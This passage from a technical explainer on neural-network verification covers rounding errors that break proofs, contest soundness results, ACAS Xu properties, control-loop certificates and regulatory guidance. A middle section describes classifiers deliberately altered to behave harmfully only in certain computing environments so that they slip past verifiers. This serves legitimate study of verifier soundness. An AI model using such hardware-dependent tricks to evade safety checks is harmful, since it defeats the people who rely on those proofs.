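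Importance sampling draws more points from regions where the rare output is more likely, then corrects for the uneven sampling. In the running example, 100 random points from the whole square usually miss the outputs above 1.99. These outputs all occur where x₁ is above 0.9, a strip that covers 5 per cent of the square. Of 100 points drawn from the strip, about five will give outputs above 1.99. Multiplying that 5 per cent by the strip's 5 per cent share of the square gives the correct probability, 0.0025.

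The alternative is to fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolate to values it has not yet produced. The running example's outputs have mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.62. Fitting a bell curve to them gives a probability of 0.017 for outputs above 1.99, which is nearly seven times the true value. It also gives a probability of 0.0016 for outputs above 2.5, which are impossible.

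Wu and Hilton tested extrapolation and importance sampling on small transformers with eight kinds of text, including English and Spanish. On their error scale, guessing a constant averaged 6.5 in one set of tests and 6.9 in the other. The better extrapolation method averaged 3.8 and 4.9, and the two importance-sampling methods averaged between 2.2 and 3.3. No method was reliable on every kind of text, and on one kind, one importance-sampling method scored 2.0 while the other scored 6.8.

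*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces them and returns an estimate of zero. It also needs the exact probability of every prompt. The better extrapolation method splits the model's internal numbers into parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. The parts are only uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

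The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of a series of more common ones. For the running example, the levels might be 1, 1.9 and 1.99. The output exceeds 1 with probability 0.31, exceeds 1.9 in 8 per cent of those cases, and exceeds 1.99 in 10 per cent of the cases where it exceeds 1.9. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 0.0025, and each of them is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. The program chooses the levels as it runs.

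*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also proposes a new family of scores for such estimates. Under ordinary squared error, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million failure scores almost perfectly, even though it implies that the failure cannot happen. Overestimates raise false alarms and divert effort from real risks. The new scores are meant to reflect the harm from both kinds of error over many orders of magnitude, and the true probability always gets the best expected score.

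## When the network that runs differs from the network that was proved

The proofs in the earlier sections concern a function over the real numbers. The deployed network runs on hardware that rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. The resulting difference in output is usually tiny, but it can still violate a bound that was proved to hold without exception. The verifier also rounds numbers and may contain bugs, so a certificate can be wrong even about the real-number network.

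### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a whole number of limited size multiplied by a power of two. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but not 2⁵³ + 1. Szász and colleagues use this gap to show that the order of a sum matters. Their example is

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

In double precision, a machine that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the precision used. Single precision, which uses 32 bits, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

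Each unit in a network adds up many terms, often hundreds, and the weights do not determine the order in which they are added. There are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and combines the results. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes together, and on some systems it changes from one run to the next.

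Rounding can break a proved bound even in the version of the running example with layer normalisation. In real arithmetic, that network computes x₂/√(x₂² + ε), which never reaches 1. Suppose x₁ is 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), x₂ is 1.2, and the machine uses single precision. The linear layer should produce 2²⁴ + 1.2 and 2²⁴ − 1.2. But single precision has steps of 2 just above 2²⁴ and steps of 1 just below it, so the machine stores 2²⁴ + 2 and 2²⁴ − 1. Their mean rounds to 2²⁴, and the normalisation returns about 1.26 and −0.63 instead of nearly 1 and −1, so the network outputs about 1.26.

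The general formula for fixed weights limits this network's output to 2. That limit still holds here because it leaves enough room for the error, which the exact bound of 1 does not.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier correctly bounds the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. A *practically sound* verifier bounds every output the deployed network can produce, including outputs that result from adding numbers in a different order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it would still analyse the real-number network.

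Szász and colleagues start their propositions with interval propagation on a sum of constants. If the verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, the final interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the deployed output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed network. But Szász and colleagues prove that, for some sums, the interval can miss the deployed output if the machine may add the numbers in any order.

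For example, computing the sum above as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 requires no rounding, so the interval contains only 1 and misses the 0 that a different order produces. Computing it as (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives an interval from 0 to 2, which covers both answers.

A verifier could therefore search for an order that covers all the others, such as the one that produces the smallest output, which would give a safe lower bound. But Szász and colleagues prove that neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute size always gives that order. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Zonotopes have the same weakness, and so do CROWN's linear bounds, which reduce to intervals in this simple case.

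To test real verifiers, researchers altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that it behaved normally in some computing environments and harmfully in others. One altered version classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. The researchers ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on four kinds of altered network.

All ten verifier configurations missed the harmful behaviour in two of the four networks. One of those two showed the behaviour in an ordinary environment. The other never showed it in the eight environments tried, although some rare orders of addition would trigger it. All ten configurations detected the behaviour in the easiest network, and four detected it in the remaining one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck.

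### Accidental and deliberate failures

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already warned that rounding could invalidate proofs. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on networks trained to resist attacks in the ordinary way. They adjusted 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs until the verifier could only just prove each one robust. They then ran the networks with five standard software implementations.

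In 82 of the 320 cases, Jia and Rinard found a permitted change to the image that altered the network's answer, although the verifier had ruled out any such change. The failure rate depended heavily on the implementation. One method for graphics processors failed in 8 of its 64 cases, while a faster method with larger rounding errors failed in 32. CROWN, which is incomplete, could not prove any of the borderline digits robust, so it produced no false proofs for them. They could still make it produce a false proof with a network designed for the purpose.

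This suggests that a loose bound might leave enough room for rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested that idea on sensitivity bounds. It used a certifier by Tobler and others that has been formally proved correct and applies the earlier test, margin > K_d · r, in exact fractions.

Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers that Tobler and others had tested. In single precision, their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision, which uses 16 bits, they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these classifiers, such as 0.3 for digits, a search through ordinary images found no false certificates in single precision.

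The result was different when Murray altered the classifiers to magnify their rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the radius that the deployed network classified differently. The search also refuted 370 of the CIFAR-10 classifier's certificates, or 7.9 per cent. More certificates may be false, because the search can miss counterexamples.

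For these small classifiers, single-precision rounding seems harmless at useful radii if whoever trained the network is honest. Engineers cannot rely on this if they accept weights from an untrusted supplier or run the network at much lower precision than Murray's main tests used.

### Contest results that depended on the hardware

Rounding also affected the 2025 verification contest, although nobody was trying to exploit it. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine used to find them but not on the machine used to check them. Earlier contests had not revealed this problem.

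The organisers therefore scored the contest twice. Under the stricter method, a counterexample counted only if it violated the specification on the checking machine. The other method allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

The report also lists each tool's incorrect results on the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
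|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Kaulen and colleagues label these figures "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Besides false proofs, the figures can therefore include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but did not supply a valid counterexample.

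Between the columns, each tool's accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its incorrect results rose. NeuralSAT, for example, lost 12 proofs and gained 12 incorrect results. The additional incorrect results are therefore proofs that conflicted with a counterexample accepted only under the tolerance.

Some of those proofs may be correct. Suppose a tool proves that the running example's output always stays below 2.0000005. The claim is true because the maximum is 2. But at (1, 1) the output is within 10⁻⁶ of violating the bound, so the tolerant method could count that input as a counterexample and penalise the tool.

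A zero in the table does not prove that a tool is sound either, because on most benchmarks the organisers could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample.

### Benchmarks with known answers

To find bugs more reliably, researchers build problems whose answers they know in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark includes both solvable and unsolvable logic puzzles, so it can catch both false proofs and false reports of a violation.

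*SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to contain counterexamples that are hard for common attacks to find. The original tests revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, all well-established verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the 2025 contest version, in which every specification was false, so any reported proof was probably the result of a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version adds a residual network, which has skip connections.

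The *SoundnessBench* networks are fairly small, and a verifier that handles them correctly might still fail on a type of layer they do not contain. The benchmark's hidden counterexamples may also become easy to find as attacks improve, so *SoundnessBench* recommends testing them against each new attack.

Ordinary benchmarks can be poor tests of soundness when their designers select few problems that have counterexamples. The designers of the small vision transformers in the 2025 contest acknowledge that their instances may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. For a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, they kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to help catch false proofs.

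### Matching the proof to the machine

One remedy for rounding errors is to fix the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues' first proposition then guarantees that interval propagation is practically sound. But the certificate applies only to that setup, so a new processor or software library may require a new proof.

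Fixing the order also makes the network harder to run efficiently. *TAO* (2025) describes libraries that give the same result on every machine, but notes their "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". It proposes accepting small differences instead, with a separate tolerance for each type of operation. If two parties disagree about a result, a procedure narrows the dispute to a single operation and checks it. The procedure can confirm that a machine ran the agreed network, but it does not prove a bound on the network's output.

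Another approach is to translate the network into ordinary program code and check it with a verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic. According to Murray, these verifiers can still handle only small networks. One benchmark for them includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and they solve few of its problems.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the difficulty. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so a sum is the same in any order, provided the total does not become too large to store. Jia and Rinard explain how a network could get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose all weights and unit outputs are multiples of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every exact sum. If the machine's error is always less than 1/512, rounding its answer to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error.

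The restricted network is a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof and may be less accurate. The 2025 contest included traffic-sign classifiers whose weights were mostly restricted to just two values, 1 and −1. The one that used only these weights classified 81.5 per cent of German signs correctly, while two that also had some real-valued parameters reached 95.3 and 96.5 per cent. Those two also used larger images, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

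Jia and Rinard warned against relying on a safety margin, where an engineer verifies robustness to changes of up to 0.1, for example, but claims it only up to 0.09999. Nothing guarantees that this gap is wide enough. They also considered exact solvers that use fractions, but these would probably be slow, and their proofs would apply only to a deployed network that also computes exactly, which no deep-learning library they knew of could support.

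### Adding a rounding allowance to a sensitivity certificate

Murray instead calculates how much room rounding needs. A sensitivity bound cannot cover the deployed network directly, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore keeps the sensitivity bound for the real-number network and adds two allowances:

margin > K_d · r + E₀ + E_r

As before, K_d bounds how fast the margin can change and r is the radius. E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original input, and E_r bounds it at every input within the radius. The justification for the formula starts from the margin that the deployed network computes at the original input. The real-number margin there can be smaller by at most E₀. Moving to another input within the radius reduces it by at most K_d · r, and the deployed network's rounding at that input can reduce it by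 at most E_r more. If the margin is still positive after all three reductions, the answer has not changed.

The allowances come from a standard bound on the error of a sum of n products. Apart from a tiny extra term for numbers near zero, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (the sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. This holds for every order of addition. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, it allows an error of about 6, which easily covers the difference between 0 and 1. Murray carries these errors forward through the layers and checks that no number becomes too large to store.

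The next table shows how the allowances affect certified accuracy in single precision. The last column uses smaller allowances, which Murray obtained by also running each network in double precision to measure the rounding error at each test input.

| Task | Ignoring the network's rounding | With allowances | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
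| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Particle physics | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 200 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the classifier of 62 kinds of character. Network size does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10, because the character classifier has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point.

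Each certificate takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. To Murray's knowledge, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating point and works on networks of this size. ERAN's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers he tested.

In double precision, the allowances for rounding error do not eliminate any certificates. In half precision, the possible errors are so large that Murray's method certifies nothing. His theory assumes standard rounding rules, so it does not cover every shortcut used in specialised hardware. It covers ReLU layers but not smooth activation functions such as tanh, which introduce their own rounding errors.

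### Proofs that another program can check

A formally verified certifier protects against programming errors, but it can be slow. Tobler and others use exact fractions, and their method takes tens of hours to bound the first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Murray computes the bounds for the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding errors.

Murray's certifier is not fully verified, though. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the theory, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python without a formal proof. Murray wrote the theory and the code with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq can catch a faulty step in the theory no matter who or what wrote it, but confidence in the Python code depends on testing and review. On the three image classifiers from Tobler and others, the code's real-number calculations exactly reproduced the outputs of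 their certifier.

Some researchers have the verifier write out a proof that a smaller program can check, because verifying all the code of a large verifier would be much harder. A claim that no counterexample exists needs more evidence than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

For the running example, a proof that f ≤ 2.5 on the square could list the three cases from the branch-and-bound search, each with the inequality that keeps f at or below 2. The checker only has to confirm that these cases cover the whole square and that each inequality is true. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so a bug in that search cannot produce a false certificate that passes.

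Proofs for real networks can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that shrink them by removing facts the verifier learned during its search but did not need for the result. The best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to verification time. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

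A checker can confirm only the statement it is given. If that statement describes the network in real arithmetic, a valid proof does not account for the deployed network's rounding errors.

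## What a certificate does and does not establish for a critical use

A certificate proves a statement about a network. Before an engineer can conclude from it that an aircraft, a robot or a chatbot is safe, four more things have to be true:

- The specification rules out the harm.
- The input region contains every input that the system will meet.
- The network that runs is the one in the proof.
- The whole system is safe if its network meets the specification.

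The evidence for these premises comes from tests, measurements and expert judgement, not from the proof, so the conclusion that the system is safe is only as certain as that evidence.

### Specifications that miss the harm

Suppose a verifier proves that a robot arm's controller never sends more than 12 volts. That rules out excessive voltage, but 6 volts in the wrong direction can still push the arm into someone, and 0 volts can make it drop a load. The bound also applies to each command separately, so it doesn't limit how far the arm moves over many commands. If the arm moves at one centimetre per second per volt, a steady 2 volts moves it 1.2 metres in a minute. The layer-normalisation theorem doesn't rule out these dangers either, and it bounds only an average voltage.

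Some harms are easier to specify because engineers already describe them in numbers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for electricity grids whose specifications cover four physical limits: power balance at each point, line capacity, generator output and voltage. The designers adjusted the permitted violation by checking how easily an attack could exceed it. This made the problem suitably difficult for a contest, but it doesn't show how large a violation a real grid can withstand.

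A specification can also cover only some of the errors that could cause harm. In the contest's object-detection benchmark, a detector passes if at least one of its boxes still finds the right object after the image changes. It could pass while also reporting obstacles that do not exist, and a car might brake for them.

### What the ten ACAS Xu properties cover

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or not to turn. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design looks up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore compressed an early version of the table into 45 neural networks that need about three megabytes.

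Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Before 2017, the main evidence of safety was 1.5 million simulated encounters. That year, *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the verifier of the same name, tested ten formal properties.

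| Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "no turn" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "No turn" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Some turn | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Some turn | 42 | Proved |
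| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | No turn | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | No turn or weak left | 1 | Refuted |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away, previous advice strong left | No turn | 1 | Proved |

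A network can satisfy the property for an approaching intruder and still fail to prevent a head-on collision, although the property sounds like a guarantee against one. The formal version covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds, the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means any separation below 500 feet, so no advice can prevent one if both are at the same altitude. The property also permits a turn in the wrong direction.

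The region for this property covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range. Only the property that forbids strong turns at large vertical separation covers the whole range of all five inputs, and Reluplex timed out on it.

A property can be refuted because the specification is wrong rather than the network. The 35 networks that ranked "no turn" as the worst option strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so they could keep an aircraft turning when the intruder was far away. The researchers later accepted this behaviour, which means that the specification was wrong. However, the refuted property about weak left turns revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already hinted at it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

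### Regions smaller than the world

A camera on a moving robot rarely stays within a certified region for long. The contest's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. It allows a shift of about 0.01 millimetres in either direction along one axis, or a rotation of about 0.00025 degrees.

A robot moving at one metre per second would cross such a region in 20 microseconds. Certifying one metre of its path would take 50,000 regions placed end to end, and a full turn on the spot would take 720,000. Each proof also assumes that the scene stays as the designers built it from a detailed three-dimensional scan, so moving a chair could put the new image outside every region.

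Language adds a further difficulty because users type sentences, while the region contains vectors. In safeNLP, the contest's sentence-classification benchmark, each region is a box around the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. *NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark, calls the mismatch between sentences and vectors the "embedding gap".

A rough calculation shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the box encloses 20 rewordings, and the 30 numbers in each vector vary independently. For each number, a new rewording's value is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the 21 values, and it falls outside the box's range only if it is the lowest or the highest. The chance that all 30 numbers fall inside is therefore (19/21)³⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 100 rewordings, it rises to about 55 per cent. Real vectors do not have independent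 entries, so the true figures will differ.

Larger boxes would cover more sentences but make the proofs harder. *NLP Verification* measures this trade-off by automatically generating new rewordings and testing how well the verified regions generalise to them. Regions built from rewordings did better than purely geometric ones, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because their shape followed the meaning more closely.

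The specification is also one-sided. It requires the classifier to recognise, for example, every vector in a box around "Are you a robot?", but it does not limit what else the classifier recognises. A classifier that treated every sentence as that question would pass every test. The chatbot would always disclose that it is a machine, as EU law requires when someone asks, but it would never answer any other question.

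### Stand-ins for the real network

A proof may not apply to the network in use because of the rounding errors described earlier, or because someone simplified the network to make it verifiable. The object detector in the 2025 contest has a much smaller core than the published detector it comes from. Another benchmark is based on a design for finding records in a database, which switches between several networks arranged in a tree. Verifiers could not handle this design, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network does not carry over to the tree.

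A certificate for a control loop also depends on the assumed timing of the controller's updates. A digital controller reads the sensors, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for verifying whole control loops, in which one benchmark uses a network to steer a pendulum. Three tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled a network with the same weights as responding continuously and found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late.

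### Collisions despite correct components

The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single run of one network, but a collision involves a long series of runs, during which the aircraft move and the system changes its advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the whole loop of advice and aircraft motion.

They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They then added a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so a program can determine what a network of any size advises by running it on each one.

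The search works backwards from all possible near mid-air collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into about 1.27 million groups. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions from which the network would have given the required advice, and repeats the process. If the search reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, then an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

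The program found such trails within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into danger. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network.

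Random simulation would probably miss the more unusual failures. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near mid-air collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches, when they were approaching each other's altitude. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near mid-air collision, but the backward search found one in which it flew at 882.

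Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. When the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounding avoids every collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, so an engineer relying on it would also have to install the rounding step. The guarantee fails at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system has a collision at 964.

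A collision found under ideal conditions is much stronger evidence than a proof of safety under the same conditions, because it shows that the system fails even when nothing else goes wrong. A real aircraft has imperfect sensors and delayed responses, so the proof may not hold in flight.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety for two simpler, openly published designs modelled on early versions of the real systems. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises the pilot to climb or descend. The 2026 control-loop contest tested it from a particular set of starting positions.

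When the aircraft was descending at 22.5 feet per second, the result depended on which of the permitted accelerations the pilot chose. The tools proved that the aircraft avoided the intruder if the pilot always chose the middle one, but they found a near mid-air collision if the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder. At 19.5 feet per second both ways of choosing were safe, and at 25.5 neither was.

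Proofs about single networks are still useful as parts of a larger argument. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) treats each proof as a contract, such as "for every input in this region, the network advises a strong right turn". A separate program can then analyze the whole system using only the contracts. For ACAS Xu, the researchers proved 125 regions safe against every wrong label and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels. Outside those regions there is no contract, so the larger proof has to allow for any advice.

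### Certificates for a whole control loop

A certificate for a control loop has to cover every step the system will take. Control engineers find a function of the state that changes in a predictable way, so they don't have to follow each path separately.

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can serve as a controller. Let the state of some machine be the pair (x₁, x₂), and suppose that each step changes it as follows:

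x₁ → x₁ − f(x₁, x₂)/4, x₂ → x₂/2

The machine is safe as long as its state stays in the square where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. A barrier function can prove this. For a system that moves in steps, one common form is a function h with two properties:

- h(x) is negative at every unsafe state.
- If h(x) is at least 0, then h is also at least 0 after the next step.

A system that starts with h at or above 0 can then never become unsafe. Here h can be 1 minus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at least 0 exactly on the square. The second number shrinks at every step, and the first never rises because f is never negative. It remains to show that x₁ cannot fall below −1. The joint bound f ≤ x₁ + 1, proved earlier for the whole square, gives

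x₁ − f/4 ≥ (3x₁ − 1)/4 ≥ −1

which completes the proof. The looser bound f ≤ x₁ + 2, from treating each ReLU separately, gives only −1.25. A verifier that used that bound without splitting would answer "unknown" about a safe machine.

A barrier function does not show that the machine reaches its target. To show that it does, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of distance from the target state. Li and colleagues require V to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and to decrease with each step from any other state. The state then settles at the target.

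No Lyapunov function exists for this machine with the target (0, 0). At (−0.5, 0) the network outputs 0, so the state never moves and no candidate function V can decrease. The machine is safe but can get stuck before it reaches the target. If the controller is f(x₁, x₂) − f(−x₁, −x₂) instead, which equals 2x₁, then x₁ and x₂ both halve at every step, and V = x₁² + x₂² falls by three quarters.

To check these conditions, α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one function and applies branch and bound to the change in V over a box of states. The change is exactly zero at the target, so the check needs a small tolerance. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, V at each step must be at most 90 per cent of its previous value plus 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually settles at no more than about 10⁻⁵, so the certificate proves that the system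 comes close to the target but not that it reaches it.

The state can also leave the box while V is falling. For example, a step from (1, 1) to (1.3, 0) would lower x₁² + x₂² from 2 to 1.69 but take the state outside the square that the verifier checked. Engineers therefore certify only a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box. In this example, that set is the disc of radius 1, which the state cannot leave as long as V keeps falling.

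### How large the verified loops are

Cersyve, the control benchmark in the 2025 verification contest, covers nine tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a network acts as the barrier function, and the designers merged it with the controller and the equations of motion into one small network. The verifier must show that every state the function accepts satisfies the safety rule and leads to a next state that the function also accepts.

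The number of variables limits this approach, as it does any method that splits the input space. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six state variables and a trillion for twelve.

Simplified physics can make a proof easier but less informative. Another benchmark in the same contest checks the stability of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) described by six state variables. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof holds only for that network. To apply the proof to the drone, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the network's output and the drone's actual motion.

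The 2026 control-loop contest mostly required less. Its tools calculate every state the system can reach within a few seconds from a small set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, including these five.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 seconds | Four tools proved it |
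| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | Two proved it, one could not decide |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Three refuted it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | No tool decided it |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 seconds | One proved it for fewer starting states |

The quadrotor proof allows for uncertainty in the drone's starting position and velocity but assumes that the drone starts perfectly level and is not rotating. One tool took 33 seconds to complete the proof, and another took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times smaller.

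None of the controllers had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifying them is difficult because the calculation is repeated, and each step starts from the slightly enlarged set of states that the previous step produced. Training can reduce this effect. On a benchmark where a robot drives around an obstacle, the CORA tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

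### Monitors and fallback controllers

An engineer who cannot verify a large network can sometimes put a small checked program around it. In the Simplex architecture, the network proposes each command and a monitor predicts the result. If the command could lead to a state from which a simple backup controller could not recover, the backup takes over.

Suppose the machine above is controlled by an arbitrary network that proposes a command c, which would change x₁ to x₁ − c/4. The monitor lets the command through if the new x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise sends 0, which leaves x₁ unchanged. The machine then stays in the square whatever the network proposes, and the proof doesn't use the network's weights.

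The proof still depends on the equations of motion, accurate measurements of x₁, and a safe fallback. A robot arm can often stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. At the distances in the head-on ACAS Xu property, no backup would have time to help.

Monitors can also check whether each input lies in a certified region, so that this doesn't have to be assumed. For a box, the monitor compares each input value with the two ends of its range. The check is practical only if the regions are large enough. MetaRoom's are so small that a moving robot would set off the alarm almost continuously.

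A verified network can monitor an unverified one. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using the small safeNLP classifiers to screen what users type before it reaches a larger language model. The guarantee would then cover only the screening, and only for inputs inside the verified boxes.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation authorities have done more than most to work out how to approve neural networks. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. To address the premise about input regions, it asks developers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, and to monitor whether inputs stay inside it. In November 2025 the agency released its first detailed proposals on trustworthy AI for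 public comment.

The guidance treats formal proof as one of several possible sources of evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined its use in a 2023 report on formal methods. Collins also contributed a benchmark to the verification contest, using networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left. Some of the benchmark's specifications limit how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to change in the right direction as readings shift, or to stay in an expected range.

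The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have worked together on ED-324, also known as ARP6983, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. A process standard sets out how to collect data, train a model, test it and document each stage. Following one gives evidence for the premises that a verifier cannot check, such as that the data represent real flights, but it does not prove a bound on any output.

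ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It is a methodology, so the user still has to choose the property and the input region. A manufacturer could follow it faithfully and still certify a region as narrow as MetaRoom's.

Aviation also has an established way to approve a system without verifying its most complex part. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to keep an unmanned aircraft within safe limits using monitors and backup functions, much as in the Simplex design.

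### Could proofs make advanced AI safe?

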